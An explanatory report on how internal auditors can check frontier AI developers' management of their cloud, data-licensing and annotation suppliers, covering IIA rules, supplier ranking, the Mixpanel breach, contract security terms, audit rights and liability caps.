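# Auditing the cloud, data and annotation suppliers of frontier AI developers

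## What do frontier AI developers buy from suppliers, and who audits it?

Frontier AI developers, often called labs, are companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train the most capable AI models. They rent most of their computing power, license or buy part of their training data, and pay other firms to recruit the people who write and grade examples for the models to learn from. Here, a supplier is any outside company that sells a developer computing power, data or human labour. In a supplier audit, someone independent of the purchase checks whether the developer controls the resulting risks.

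Supplier audits are usually called "third-party audits", which causes confusion because writing on AI safety mostly uses that term for audits *by* outsiders, such as an independent group testing a lab's model before release. Internal auditors use it for audits *of* outsiders, which are the subject here. An audit can be both, as when a developer hires a consultancy to inspect its cloud provider, so the test is whose controls are being inspected. A control is a measure that prevents or detects a specified failure, such as a monthly review of who can open a storage system, rather than a general promise to take security seriously.

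The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, uses the second meaning in its rules. IIA's *Third-Party Topical Requirement* (2025) defines a third party as an external individual, group or entity with which an organisation sets up a business relationship to obtain products or services, and includes that party's subcontractors. Under the requirement, the buying organisation stays accountable for the risks to its objectives even when somebody else does the work. If a thief copies a model from a rented machine, for example, the AI lab may have a claim against the cloud company, but it still has to answer to its own board.

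### The three groups of suppliers

| Group | What it holds | Worst plausible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Compute providers: hyperscalers, GPU clouds, operators of leased data centres | Model weights, training data, users' prompts, credentials | Theft of the weights, tampering, a long outage |
| Data licensors | The original data and the record of who owns it | Data the developer had no right to use, or data that someone has tampered with |
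| Annotation contractors | Task instructions, samples of model output, credentials, workers' personal data | False labels, leaked instructions, theft of workers' data |

Compute providers include hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google), and GPU clouds, smaller companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips. More recently, developers have also leased data centres run by partners. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes one such arrangement, Anthropic Direct, based on Anthropic's IPO prospectus. Partners secure the land, power and buildings and continue to manage the data centres, while Anthropic rents the capacity. This makes Anthropic less dependent on the hyperscalers, but it still depends on the partners as suppliers.

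A compute provider holds the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a chip has to load them into memory to run the model. Whoever controls the machine could therefore copy them unless some technical barrier prevents it. A developer can wait out an outage, and it can retrain after tampering if it notices, but copying is the one failure in the table that nobody can undo. Compute providers also pick up business information. According to Forlini, Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are its competitors, investors and customers as well as its suppliers, may gain insight into its operations and computing needs.

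Data licensors hold less that belongs to the developer, and the main risk comes from the data they supply. A publisher or data broker might sell text it had no right to sell, or a dataset in which someone has planted misleading material. The developer may find out only after training, when removing the data can require retraining the model. Its main protection is data provenance, the record of where data came from, who held rights in it and how it was changed. The seller often has the fullest version of that record. Web pages that a developer collects itself make up a large part of training data, but they have no supplier in this sense.

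Annotation contractors recruit and manage the people who write, rate or label training data. A worker might read two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and the developer then trains the model to give the kind of answer that workers prefer. Workers need instructions, which reveal what the developer wants its next model to be good at, and they often need logins to the developer's tools. The contractor also keeps personal records on a large and scattered workforce. The breach at Mercor, a contractor that several developers used at once, showed that leaks from such firms are a real danger. False labels are harder to notice, because if workers guess or paste in a chatbot's answers, the model is trained on them without any visible error.

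The audit profession's standard tools fit some of these failures better than others. The IIA's list of third-party risks has eleven categories, from insolvency to trade sanctions. It clearly covers theft, outages and lawsuits but has no obvious category for false labels. The nearest are failures of integrity and failure to achieve objectives, so an auditor working through the list could easily pass a dataset that arrived on time and met the contract but whose false labels taught the model errors.

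### One model, from purchased data to rented chips

OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on the EU market on 23 April 2026. It has published enough about the model for an outsider to trace it through most of these suppliers, though many of them are not named.

EU law requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train a general-purpose model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of text, more than a billion images, and over a million hours each of audio and video. Some of this came from public datasets, OpenAI's own web crawler and the users of its products. OpenAI also obtained private datasets in all four formats from third parties it does not name. Asked whether it had signed commercial licences with rightsholders, it ticked "other" rather than "yes" or "no", and described broad partnerships that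 may include the right to show a partner's content in its products, access to unpublished archives, or both. Such deals are awkward to audit because the data may be only one clause in an agreement about something else.

OpenAI reports that it and its suppliers created data for a wide variety of tasks, some of it with experienced professionals whose examples represent real office work. It also generated synthetic data, which is training data written by AI models, using its own models, including GPT-5.4, and models from third parties. Synthetic data makes it harder to decide what an audit should cover, because a flaw in something OpenAI bought for GPT-5.4 could in principle have reached GPT-5.5 through the older model's output, without any new purchase to examine.

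Anthropic discloses about as much. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 confirms that the company holds commercial licences and has private datasets from third parties, but describes those datasets only as covering "diverse domains and content types". In its assessment *Claude Opus 5*, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, found that Anthropic's disclosures described no individual dataset except Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Unlike a lab's internal auditors, outsiders can't read the contracts, so they can't judge whether an audit of data suppliers covered the right companies.

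The names of computing suppliers are public. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that the company trained GPT-5.5 in Abilene, Texas, on Oracle's cloud with Nvidia GB200 systems. OpenAI calls Abilene its own flagship site, which is misleading about ownership. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an entry in the research group's directory of large data centres, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, but Oracle does not operate the facility. DatacenterDynamics' *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene* also names Crusoe, which was developing the campus in partnership with Oracle, and Lancium, which owns the land.

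The company that runs the building supplies Oracle, which in turn supplies OpenAI. Auditors call such a company a subservice organisation when the supplier's service partly depends on that company's controls. Even if Oracle managed its software perfectly, the weights would be at risk if the building's operator let the wrong person into the hall. The timing of an inspection also matters, because Epoch AI estimates that only two of the eight buildings were running when GPT-5.5 came out. An inspection of the finished campus would therefore mostly cover halls that had no part in training the model.

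More companies become involved once a model is in use. OpenAI's public list of sub-processors, the outside firms that handle its business customers' data on its behalf, had 19 entries in July 2026. Six of them supply cloud infrastructure: Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and the chip company Cerebras. The list doesn't match models to providers, so some of the six may not hold GPT-5.5's weights. According to the list, when OpenAI's models flag content as breaking its rules, OpenAI may share samples with human reviewers at TaskUs, in the Philippines, or at Accenture, in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. The rows of the table above therefore overlap, because a firm that sells labour can also end up holding users' prompts.

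### Who checks what

The internal audit profession's standard scheme for dividing this work within a company is the Three Lines Model, which the IIA revised in July 2026. The first line owns and manages risk through daily work, the second offers expertise, monitoring and challenge, and the third, internal audit, gives independent assurance without making management decisions (Mims, 2026, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*).

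For a lab's suppliers, the first line is the team that buys, such as the engineers who rent chips or the researchers who order labelled examples. They choose the supplier and deal with it every day. Because they badly want the delivery, a supplier-risk team in the second line should set the conditions. It decides what checks a supplier must pass before anyone signs, which suppliers need the closest watch, and what happens when one falls short. Internal audit then tests whether both teams do what they are supposed to do, and reports to the board. An internal auditor who had helped to pick the cloud provider could not credibly audit that choice. The IIA also requires safeguards when the head of internal audit takes on second-line duties, which seems likely enough at companies that have grown as fast as the leading labs.

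The fourth checker is an accounting firm that the supplier pays. A cloud company with thousands of customers can't let each of them inspect its systems, so the firm examines the company's controls and writes one report for all of them, called a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report. The version that matters most here, SOC 2, covers security and related matters.

Suppose a cloud provider's managers review every month which of its engineers can reach the machines where a lab keeps its weights. The accounting firm picks some months and checks that the review took place. The lab's supplier-risk team reads the firm's report and should follow up on any problems. The lab's internal auditors check that the team obtained the report, understood it and followed up. Each check is further removed from the machines than the one before, and the internal auditors' evidence is a record that the team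 read a report about a sample of reviews.

### Why internal audit seldom inspects the supplier itself

*Key insights on IIA's Third-Party Topical Requirement* (Banks and Walker, 2026), by two advisers at the accounting firm PwC Ireland, stresses that internal auditors' own rule on third parties, in force since 15 September 2026, does not require them to audit those parties. The rule sets a minimum for what auditors must assess when they do take up the subject, and nearly all of that concerns the buyer: how it selects suppliers, ranks them by risk, monitors them and ends the relationship. Not every developer has to have an internal audit unit, either. The IIA acknowledges that not all organisations need one, and a lab without one can hire an outside firm for the same work.

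The more practical reason is that internal auditors have no authority over another company's staff. They can demand documents from colleagues and take a refusal to the board, but their access to a supplier depends on a right to audit, a contract clause that lets the customer, or someone it appoints, inspect the supplier.

Audit clauses can be narrow. OpenAI supplies models to businesses, and its *Data Processing Addendum* sets out the audit terms it offers them. A customer's audit must disturb OpenAI's business as little as possible, must be necessary to confirm that OpenAI is handling the customer's data as agreed, and may take place at most once a year. Where data protection law permits, OpenAI may provide a summary of its audit reports instead. A lab renting from a much larger cloud company should not expect better audit terms by default.

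There is also a decent argument for auditing the lab rather than its suppliers. Most of what a lab can change is in its own operations, such as which supplier gets the sensitive work, how much that supplier can see, and how quickly the lab withdraws a login when a project ends. An auditor who finds a weakness there can get it fixed, but if the weakness is at a hyperscaler, the auditor can only write to the company about it.

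However, a lab could have an excellent process for managing suppliers and still use one whose controls don't work, and an audit of the process alone would find no problem. IIA partly addresses this by telling auditors to assess, among other controls, the ongoing monitoring of suppliers. That monitoring must include "verifying the reliability of the information provided", so an auditor can fault a supplier-risk team that accepts everything a supplier says without checking. But if the supplier provides only a report, the team has little to verify it against.

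Direct inspection makes most sense where the stakes are high and the supplier is small enough, or dependent enough on the lab, to agree to it. An annotation contractor that earns much of its income from one developer will probably agree, and the operator of a data centre with a single tenant might too. Subcontractors are harder to inspect because IIA's rule covers audits of them only as far as the supplier's contract with the buyer allows. For an OpenAI auditor to read the door logs at Abilene, the contract with Oracle would need to extend the right of inspection to whoever runs the building.

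## How does an internal auditor test a developer's management of its suppliers?

The developer holds most of the evidence in its payment ledgers, login records and contract files, so the auditor can do most of the work without a supplier's permission. The auditor starts with the third-party rule that the IIA issued on 15 September 2025. The rule is available as a short, free PDF on the IIA's website, and a paid edition adds a user guide and a form for recording conformance.

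The rule is a professional standard, not a law, and it applies to auditors, not to AI companies. The IIA's standards cover anyone who provides internal audit services, whether the company employs them or hires them from outside (IIA, 2024). An accounting firm that runs a lab's internal audit therefore has to follow the rule, but a security consultancy that the lab's engineers hire to test a supplier does not. IIA Switzerland, the association's Swiss body, notes that an internal audit unit that outsources an engagement stays responsible for conformance. The rule is enforced mainly through quality assessments, in which reviewers examine an audit unit's own work. Now that the rule is in effect, the IIA requires these assessments to cover it.

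Auditors have a fair amount of room for judgement. Under the IIA's *Topical Requirements Application Guidance* (2025), the rule applies once a risk exceeds a threshold based on the company's risk appetite, meaning how much risk its board and senior managers will accept. Auditors can leave out requirements that don't fit if they record why, and in exceptional cases they can "conform or explain". A shortage of staff or skills doesn't excuse them from assessing the risk, and the head of internal audit has to tell the board about the shortage. The threshold is the weak point, because a lab whose leaders tolerate a lot of supplier risk could keep the subject out of its audit plan without breaking the rule.

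### What the rule asks

The IIA divides the requirements into governance, risk management and controls.

On governance, the auditor assesses whether the company has a formal process for deciding to use an outside firm. A lab might, for example, have to justify sending a labelling task to a contractor when its own staff could do it. The auditor also looks for policies that cover the whole relationship, clear roles held by competent people, and timely reports on the riskiest suppliers to the people who need them, who may include the board.

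Risk management also has four requirements. The company should have a standard process for handling supplier risk, and should regularly assess and rank its suppliers, including subcontractors. Its response to each risk should match the ranking. It also needs a way to escalate problems, and if a supplier ignores them, managers have to decide whether to end the relationship.

The nine controls roughly follow the life of a contract:

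- due diligence, with an approved case for using the supplier
- contracting according to policy
- review and signature of the final contract, with a named person in charge of it
- an accurate, complete and current list of suppliers
- onboarding
- continuing monitoring
- corrective action when a supplier falls short
- tracking of expiry and renewal dates
- an exit plan, which covers replacing the supplier, recovering or destroying data and withdrawing access

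The rule calls for "robust" due diligence and "adequate" responses to risk but doesn't define either word. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether the same lab passes, so they also need more specific criteria.

### Do developers have internal auditors?

Very little is public about how internal auditors test a frontier AI developer's management of its suppliers. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public and has applied to list on Nasdaq, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Nasdaq does not require an internal audit function, although many of its larger listed companies have one, according to Cooley's *NYSE Proposes Extending Internal Audit Transition Period*. The New York Stock Exchange does require one. Davis Polk's *NYSE IPO Companies Gain a Transition Period to Meet Internal Audit Requirements* describes the function's job as giving managers and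 the board's audit committee ongoing assessments of risk management and internal control. The exchange has proposed extending the time newly listed companies have to set up the function from one year to five.

US securities law requires public companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting. Those controls help a company confirm that an invoice from a GPU cloud is genuine, but they have little to do with whether the cloud's engineers can copy the developer's model.

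OpenAI announced wider supplier reviews after a breach in November 2025, which is some indirect evidence that it has staff who assess suppliers. It did not say who would carry out the reviews or whether anyone independent would check the results. The engagement below therefore describes how an audit should run, based on the IIA's rule and ordinary audit practice, rather than what any lab is known to do.

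### Building the supplier list

The auditor first asks the supplier-risk team for its list of suppliers, then looks for companies missing from it. Checking the listed names against contracts shows that those suppliers exist but cannot reveal unlisted ones. To find those, the auditor has to start from records that other teams keep for other purposes.

The auditor can start with payments, including those on company credit cards, then collect single sign-on logs and the legal team's contract files. Single sign-on lets staff open many outside services with one company login, so its logs show which services they actually use. The auditor then matches all these records by company name, and most of the useful findings come from mismatches. The matching is tedious because one supplier may trade under several names or bill through a reseller.

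| What the records show | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| Payments but no contract | Someone bought the service on a card and accepted standard terms online |
| Logins but no payments | The service is free or on trial, or the lab pays for it through a cloud company's marketplace |
| A contract but no recent payments or logins | The work has ended, but the supplier may still hold data or working credentials |
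| Payments and a contract but no logins | The supplier receives data automatically, or its staff work inside the lab's systems |

All of these sources can miss a free service that receives data automatically. A few lines of code on a web page can send visitors' details to another company without any employee logging in. The auditor should therefore also ask engineers which outside addresses the lab's websites and servers send data to. The auditor can also compare the lab's public disclosures with its internal records. If OpenAI's published list of sub-processors included a company that its internal list lacked, that discrepancy would be a finding.

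Subcontractors are harder to identify, since the lab doesn't pay them directly and its staff may never log in to their systems. The auditor can check whether contracts require suppliers to disclose their subcontractors, and whether the lab has recorded those disclosures.

### Why ranking by spend fails

No lab can watch hundreds of suppliers equally closely, so the supplier-risk team has to rank them. Ranking by spend alone can put a supplier too low on the list if it charges very little but has access to something valuable. Spend is easy to measure because the finance system already holds the figures, and it matters for some risks, such as losing a large prepayment to a bankrupt supplier.

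OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) describes such a case. Mixpanel, an analytics company, recorded how people used the website for OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies build products on its models. On 9 November 2025 Mixpanel learned that an attacker had got into part of its systems and exported a dataset. The attack had started the day before with phishing by text message, according to a statement by Mixpanel's chief executive reported by CyberInsider. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, and gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November.

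The data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account IDs. OpenAI reported that the attacker got no chats, passwords, API keys or payment details, and that its own systems were not breached. It stopped using Mixpanel and warned customers that criminals could use the information for phishing.

OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it paid Mixpanel or how it had ranked the company. Web analytics must cost a tiny fraction of what OpenAI spends on chips, so a ranking by spend would have put Mixpanel near the bottom. I would not conclude from the breach alone that OpenAI's ranking was bad, because Mixpanel didn't hold anything as sensitive as model weights and a sensible scheme might have placed it in the middle. Even a middle ranking should have been high enough for someone to ask whether an analytics company needed customers' names and email addresses, when random identifiers might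 have been enough.

Another common method, multiplying likelihood by impact, can rank a likely but moderate loss above an unlikely but severe one. Suppose a lab scores both from 1 to 5. A supplier that might leak a mailing list gets 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact, which makes 12. A GPU cloud that might lose the model's weights gets 2 and 5, which makes 10, so the lab would monitor the mailing list supplier more closely. The IIA lets a company's leaders declare some types of risk intolerable even when they are unlikely. A lab could therefore put every supplier that can copy the weights, alter training data or create logins in the top tier, whatever its score.

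The auditor tests the ranking by re-ranking a sample of suppliers based on the permissions they actually have. Many companies rank suppliers from questionnaires that the suppliers fill in. The draft of the IIA's *Third-Party Topical Requirement User Guide* (2025) suggests checking that the right people completed them and that someone reviewed the answers. Permissions are better evidence because a supplier may not know how much access the lab's engineers have given it.

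Rankings also go out of date. An annotation contractor might start with a small pilot on public text, and six months later its workers might be grading answers from an unreleased model under the same contract. If the team only reviews the ranking at renewal, it will miss the change.

### From the files to a closed finding

The auditor then examines the files of all top-tier suppliers and a random sample of the rest, whose size depends on how much error the auditor can tolerate. Sampling the lower tiers can help the auditor find suppliers that should have been ranked higher.

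The IIA's draft guide suggests evidence of due diligence such as a site visit, SOC reports and checks on the supplier's finances and security. The auditor can often learn more from the dates of these documents than from their contents. If the security review is dated three weeks after the contract, the team reviewed the supplier after somebody had already decided to use it. The auditor can also compare the date the contract was signed with the date of the supplier's first login, since engineers in a hurry may give a contractor access before the contract is signed.

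The auditor checks the contract file for the required approvals, a named manager and the security terms set by the lab's policy for the supplier's tier. The draft guide's examples include a right to audit that extends to subcontractors, or proof that a reputable independent firm has audited the supplier.

Monitoring is easier to fake, because a supplier-risk team can file a SOC report every year without reading it. The auditor therefore looks for signs that someone read it, such as a question to the supplier about an exception and a reply that answers it. The auditor can also compare the file's description of the data with a sample of what the supplier actually receives. OpenAI first described the people affected by the Mixpanel breach as API users. In December it added that they included some ChatGPT users who had submitted help-centre tickets or logged in to the API website. OpenAI said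 it had notified everyone at the same time and was only clarifying its public description. If a supplier's file had the same gap, the team might rank the supplier on incomplete information.

To test how the developer ends supplier relationships, the auditor should choose former suppliers from old payment records, because the current supplier list may omit them. If a contract ended on 31 March and the developer disabled the last account on 9 June, the supplier had 70 days of access it shouldn't have had. Data is harder to check than logins. When OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its products, it stopped sending Mixpanel new data, but this did not remove the data Mixpanel already had. An auditor would want confirmation that Mixpanel had returned or destroyed that data. OpenAI did not mention this in its statement.

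The last step is to track known problems until they are resolved. The auditor picks issues from the team's log, incident reports and earlier audits, and checks who was responsible, when the fix was due and what evidence shows that it works. A supplier's promise of a fix is not enough to close a finding. A manager can legitimately close a finding by accepting the risk if they have the authority and the reasons are on file. This may be the only option when the lab can't replace a cloud provider, and the board should then know what risk the lab has accepted.

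After the Mixpanel breach, OpenAI promised expanded security reviews across its suppliers and stricter requirements for all of them. An internal auditor could compare the suppliers OpenAI has reviewed since then with its full list, and check whether OpenAI added the stricter requirements to contracts it had signed before the breach.

### What the auditor can test against

General standards provide much of the missing detail. The 2022 edition of ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, has five controls on suppliers. They cover supplier relationships, contracts, the technology supply chain, monitoring and cloud services. ISO 42001, its counterpart for AI, adds controls on how an organisation acquires data and records where it came from, which makes it more useful when the suppliers are data licensors or annotation contractors. SP 800-161, a guide from the US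 National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers cybersecurity throughout the supply chain and is the most detailed of the three on subcontractors.

The IIA encourages auditors to compare such standards with its rule and follow whichever is stricter. Auditors can also rely on another assessor's work if they document it and judge the evidence sufficient. None of the three standards sets a level of protection for model weights.

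*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation RAND, contains the best-known scale for rating security. It defines five levels by the attackers that a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers that the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
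| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

An attacker needs only one copy of the weights, so the least secure location determines the model's security level. If a lab keeps a model with three cloud companies, two at SL4 and one at SL2, the model is at SL2. An auditor who tests only the lab's own offices, or only its largest provider, can't support a claim about the model's overall security.

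The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers show they comply with the EU's AI Act, is more specific about measures. Its safety and security chapter asks developers of the most capable models to state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing. Its measures include encrypting the weights, restricting physical access to data centres and keeping a register of every device and location that stores the weights. The register is particularly useful because an auditor can compare it with the supplier list and immediately record a finding for any outside company that stores weights but is missing from the top tier. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has published an example safety framework based mainly on that chapter, which an auditor could use to look for gaps in a developer's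 own framework.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, turns some of a developer's promises into legal criteria. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, describes large developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates. Anthropic said when it endorsed the bill that developers face fines if they don't keep the commitments in their frameworks. Anthropic's own framework covers the protection of model weights. A weakness at a cloud provider could put a developer with such a commitment in breach of its framework, even if the developer's systems worked as intended.

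The bill also called for developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The Mixpanel breach was far less serious than such an incident, but Mixpanel took 16 days after learning of the attack to give OpenAI the affected data. An auditor should check that suppliers holding model weights are required to give the developer details of a breach sooner than that.

Developers' own frameworks can be the hardest criteria to apply, partly because they keep changing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, so an audit covering the whole year would have to judge some evidence against an older version. An earlier version required Anthropic to assess whether its more capable models were highly protected against non-state attackers trying to steal the weights, and to document how models in a partner's environment would meet that standard.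 When Anthropic first applied those protections in May 2025, it listed measures such as limits on how fast data can leave its systems and two-person authorisation for sensitive actions. An auditor would need to establish whether each measure also works on rented machines, where the cloud company controls the underlying layers.

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the earlier commitment covered attacks by corporate espionage teams, including those at the companies hosting Anthropic's models. It argues that Anthropic probably couldn't withstand such attacks, because weights are at most as secure as the compute provider that hosts them. Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, responded with a note on the post, but outsiders can't settle the question without seeing the arrangements with each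 provider. An internal auditor can ask for the document that explains how each partner's environment meets the standard. If the document assumes that the provider's staff are trustworthy, the board should know that the commitment depends on that assumption.

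## Which security terms can a developer put in a supplier contract, and what are they worth?

A developer that relies on a supplier's staff can at least use the contract to set out how the supplier should choose, restrict and monitor them. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft publish the security terms they ask their own suppliers to accept. Anthropic does not appear to publish an equivalent. The big cloud companies also publish the terms on which they sell, which give customers much less protection. Both sets of terms are starting points for negotiation. A developer that spends billions on computing will negotiate its own contract, which usually stays confidential, so its auditors may find better or worse terms than the published ones.

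### Keeping intruders and impostors out

A security schedule is a list of protections in the contract, meant to stop an attacker from reaching the lab's data through a supplier with weaker defences. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) require encryption, multi-factor login and logs that tie every administrator's action to a named person. Some of the requirements are precise enough to test, such as disabling a departing worker's credentials within one business day and reviewing who has access at least every quarter. Others call for "industry standard" practices, which are hard to audit because almost any supplier can claim to follow them. An auditor should recommend replacing these with numerical requirements when the contract comes up for renewal.

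Staff screening is meant to keep the supplier itself from letting in the wrong person, such as someone who applied under a false name. OpenAI requires identity checks for all of a supplier's workers and, where the law allows, background checks for anyone who will see its data or help deliver the work. It can also run its own checks. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026), which cover firms that do consulting or technical work for OpenAI or its customers, go further. They require the strictest level of identity checking in NIST's standard and a search of criminal records for the previous seven years. Workers on an OpenAI engagement also need OpenAI's approval to do similar work for another AI lab at the same time. The rule doesn't stop the firm from putting a different team on a rival's project, or the worker from joining that team once the OpenAI work ends.

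Google sets the most physical security rules for suppliers. Its *Information Protection Addendum* (2024) requires a "clean room" when at least 15 of a supplier's people work from the supplier's own site and can see Google's protected information on Google's systems. They have to work in a closed area with cameras and guards, where nobody may bring a phone or a bag. An annotation contractor whose workers work from home in a dozen countries can't offer that, so a lab that wants a clean room has to accept a smaller pool of workers.

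### Reaching the supplier's own suppliers

Limits on subcontracting stop a supplier from passing the lab's data to a company the lab has never assessed. In its data addendum for suppliers, OpenAI (2023) generally permits subcontractors but requires 30 days' notice before a new one handles its data. OpenAI can object for any reason and, if the objection can't be settled, end the contract and get back the unused part of its prepayment. Google requires its written permission in advance. I think requiring permission is safer, because under a notice rule a new subcontractor can start work after 30 days even if nobody at the lab has read the notice.

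OpenAI's Supplier Code of Conduct (2026) requires suppliers to get approval for any AI tool that handles OpenAI's data or work products. A rule that covered only subcontractors would miss a worker who pastes confidential instructions into a chatbot, which sends them to another company without a subcontract.

A lab's approval of a subcontractor doesn't bind the subcontractor to anything, so the lab also needs a flow-down clause, which obliges the supplier to put the same duties into its own contracts. OpenAI requires safeguards "at least as stringent" as its own and holds the supplier fully liable for what a subcontractor does with its data. However, a right to inspect may not count as a safeguard, so unless the flow-down clause names that right, a subcontractor could accept every security measure and still refuse to admit OpenAI's auditor.

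### Breaches and endings

A deadline for reporting a breach gives the lab time to cancel logins and warn people before the attacker does more damage. OpenAI allows its suppliers 48 hours, or 24 for professional services firms, and Google allows 72. OpenAI counts from when the supplier becomes aware of a suspected incident, while Google counts from when the supplier becomes aware of an actual incident or is reasonably certain that one occurred. Reaching that certainty might take an investigator another week.

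Neither deadline starts until the supplier notices something. *G.3 Manage suppliers* in P-SSCRM, a framework for software supply-chain risk, therefore pairs the duty to report a leak with a duty to monitor for one.

A fast first notice can also contain very little information. Mixpanel took 16 days to hand over the affected data. It could have met a 48-hour deadline with a two-line email and still left OpenAI unable to tell its customers anything useful. OpenAI's terms require details where possible and updates afterwards, but they set no deadline for the full list of people affected. It seems worth asking for one.

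Return and deletion clauses deal with data the supplier still holds after the contract ends, though they cannot erase what workers remember about the lab's instructions. OpenAI's 2023 addendum requires the supplier to certify that it has made the data unrecoverable on all media. The 2025 security measures let the supplier keep backups until its own schedule calls for deleting them, so an auditor who finds a deletion certificate should ask when the last backup expires. The professional services terms require firms to keep most confidential data for seven years unless another agreed period applies, which may help an investigator later but also leaves more data to steal.

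Exit terms help a lab that can't leave a supplier because the supplier holds what it needs. The standard customer agreement from Amazon's cloud division (AWS, 2026) lets AWS end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. The customer then has another 30 days to retrieve its content, provided it has paid its bills. Thirty days is probably enough to copy a set of model weights, but not to find tens of thousands of replacement chips. Google gets better terms when it is the buyer. If an outsourcing supplier's failures give Google grounds to suspend access or leave, the supplier pays Google's reasonable costs of moving the work elsewhere.

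### The right to audit, from both sides

OpenAI gives itself two audit rights over suppliers. The security measures let it or an auditor it appoints review relevant books, records and facilities on reasonable notice, until a year after the contract ends. The 2023 data addendum lets it audit only when the law or a regulator requires it or when it reasonably believes the supplier has broken the contract. Under the addendum, it usually has to give ten business days' notice, but not if it suspects a data breach. The addendum prevails where the two conflict, so a supplier could argue that only the narrower right applies. I doubt that argument would succeed, since an extra right isn't necessarily a conflict, but one sentence in the contract would rule it out.

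Google publishes both the terms it asks of suppliers and the terms it offers customers, so the two can be compared. The right-hand column below comes from Google's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*.

| Term | Google buying | Google Cloud selling |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Google may audit once a year where the supplier processes personal information | The customer may inspect if privacy law requires Google to allow it |
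| Independent reports | Google "may agree" to accept recent ones instead of auditing | Reading Google's reports counts as the customer's audit |
| Subcontractors | Written permission first | General permission in advance, with a chance to object |
| Breach notice | Within 72 hours of discovery | "Promptly and without undue delay" |
| Data at the end | Prompt return, with certified deletion on request | Deletion within 180 days, after a recovery period of up to 30 days |

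The row on reports matters most. As a buyer, Google decides whether a supplier's report is good enough, but when it sells, the customer's ordinary audit right is only to read certificates and SOC reports by an auditor Google appointed. If privacy law entitles the customer to an inspection, Google may charge for it, and the customer must get Google's agreement on its scope and length. Google can also reject an outside auditor who is a competitor or, in its reasonable opinion, unqualified or not independent.

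The condition about privacy law depends on Google's definition of that law, which refers to personal data. An AI lab's most valuable files, its model weights and training methods, mostly aren't personal data. A lab might get an inspection because it stores users' prompts on Google's machines, but the agreed scope might leave out the systems that hold the weights. By accepting the addendum, customers also agree that Google's measures provide security appropriate to the risk. An internal auditor should ask who at the lab made that assessment and what evidence they had.

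Under a clause in Law Insider's *Audit Reports*, a collection of contract wording, AWS also gives customers a copy of its audit report on written request and under a confidentiality agreement, so that the customer "can reasonably verify" that AWS is keeping its promises. The sections of the main customer agreement on security, customer responsibilities, termination and liability give customers no right of inspection.

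The "Auditing Compliance" section of Microsoft's addendum for cloud customers can vary in reach by product. For a tool that scans data held in other companies' clouds, Microsoft excludes those companies' computers and data centres from its audit commitments. A lab whose cloud provider uses another company's premises should check for a similar exclusion. According to The Language Firm's *The Vendor Language Brief · No. 002* (2026), Microsoft promises notice of a breach "promptly and without undue delay" but, like Google, sets no specific deadline.

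Suppliers can also change these terms. PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026) reports that Microsoft now gives customers 30 days' notice, down from six months, before a new AI subcontractor can handle their data. AWS can change its customer agreement by posting a new version, which binds customers who keep using the service. The auditor has to judge older evidence against the version in force at the time, as with a lab's own safety framework.

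Microsoft treats its own suppliers quite differently. Its *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) requires them to declare every year that they comply. Those with riskier work also need independent evidence, either an acceptable certificate or an assessment they pay for. A supplier that misses the deadline gets a "Red" status, and Microsoft's purchasing system blocks new orders for work the programme covers. I find this more convincing than most of the legal wording, because an engineer who wants to use the supplier can't quietly ignore the result.

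The assessor's letter is the weak point. Microsoft's *SSPA Independent Assessment Report Template (v12 DPR)* (2026) says the letter must not include any requirement the supplier can't meet, and that the supplier must fix such problems before submitting it. This gets problems fixed, but every letter Microsoft accepts shows no failures, whether the supplier started with none or thirty. Assessors must give Microsoft their testing records if it asks, and an auditor would learn more from those.

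### What the money clauses pay for

A liability cap limits how much one side can claim from the other. The AWS agreement sets the cap at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months for the services that gave rise to the liability. It also excludes some losses completely, including lost profits and "the value of your content".

Suppose a lab buys storage for $20 million a year and AI chips for $2 billion a year from a cloud company on these terms. One of the cloud company's employees copies documents describing how the lab trains its models, and a competitor obtains them and catches up six months sooner. During those six months, the lab loses a tenth of its $1.5 billion monthly revenue, or $900 million. If half of that would have been profit, the lab has lost $450 million in profit. It also spends $5 million investigating. These figures are invented, and the real loss could be close to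 zero if the competitor already knew the methods.

| | Leak from storage | Leak from rented chips |
|---|---|---|
| Cap (12 months' fees) | $20 million | $2 billion |
| Total loss | $455 million | $455 million |
| Loss left after the exclusions | $5 million | $5 million |
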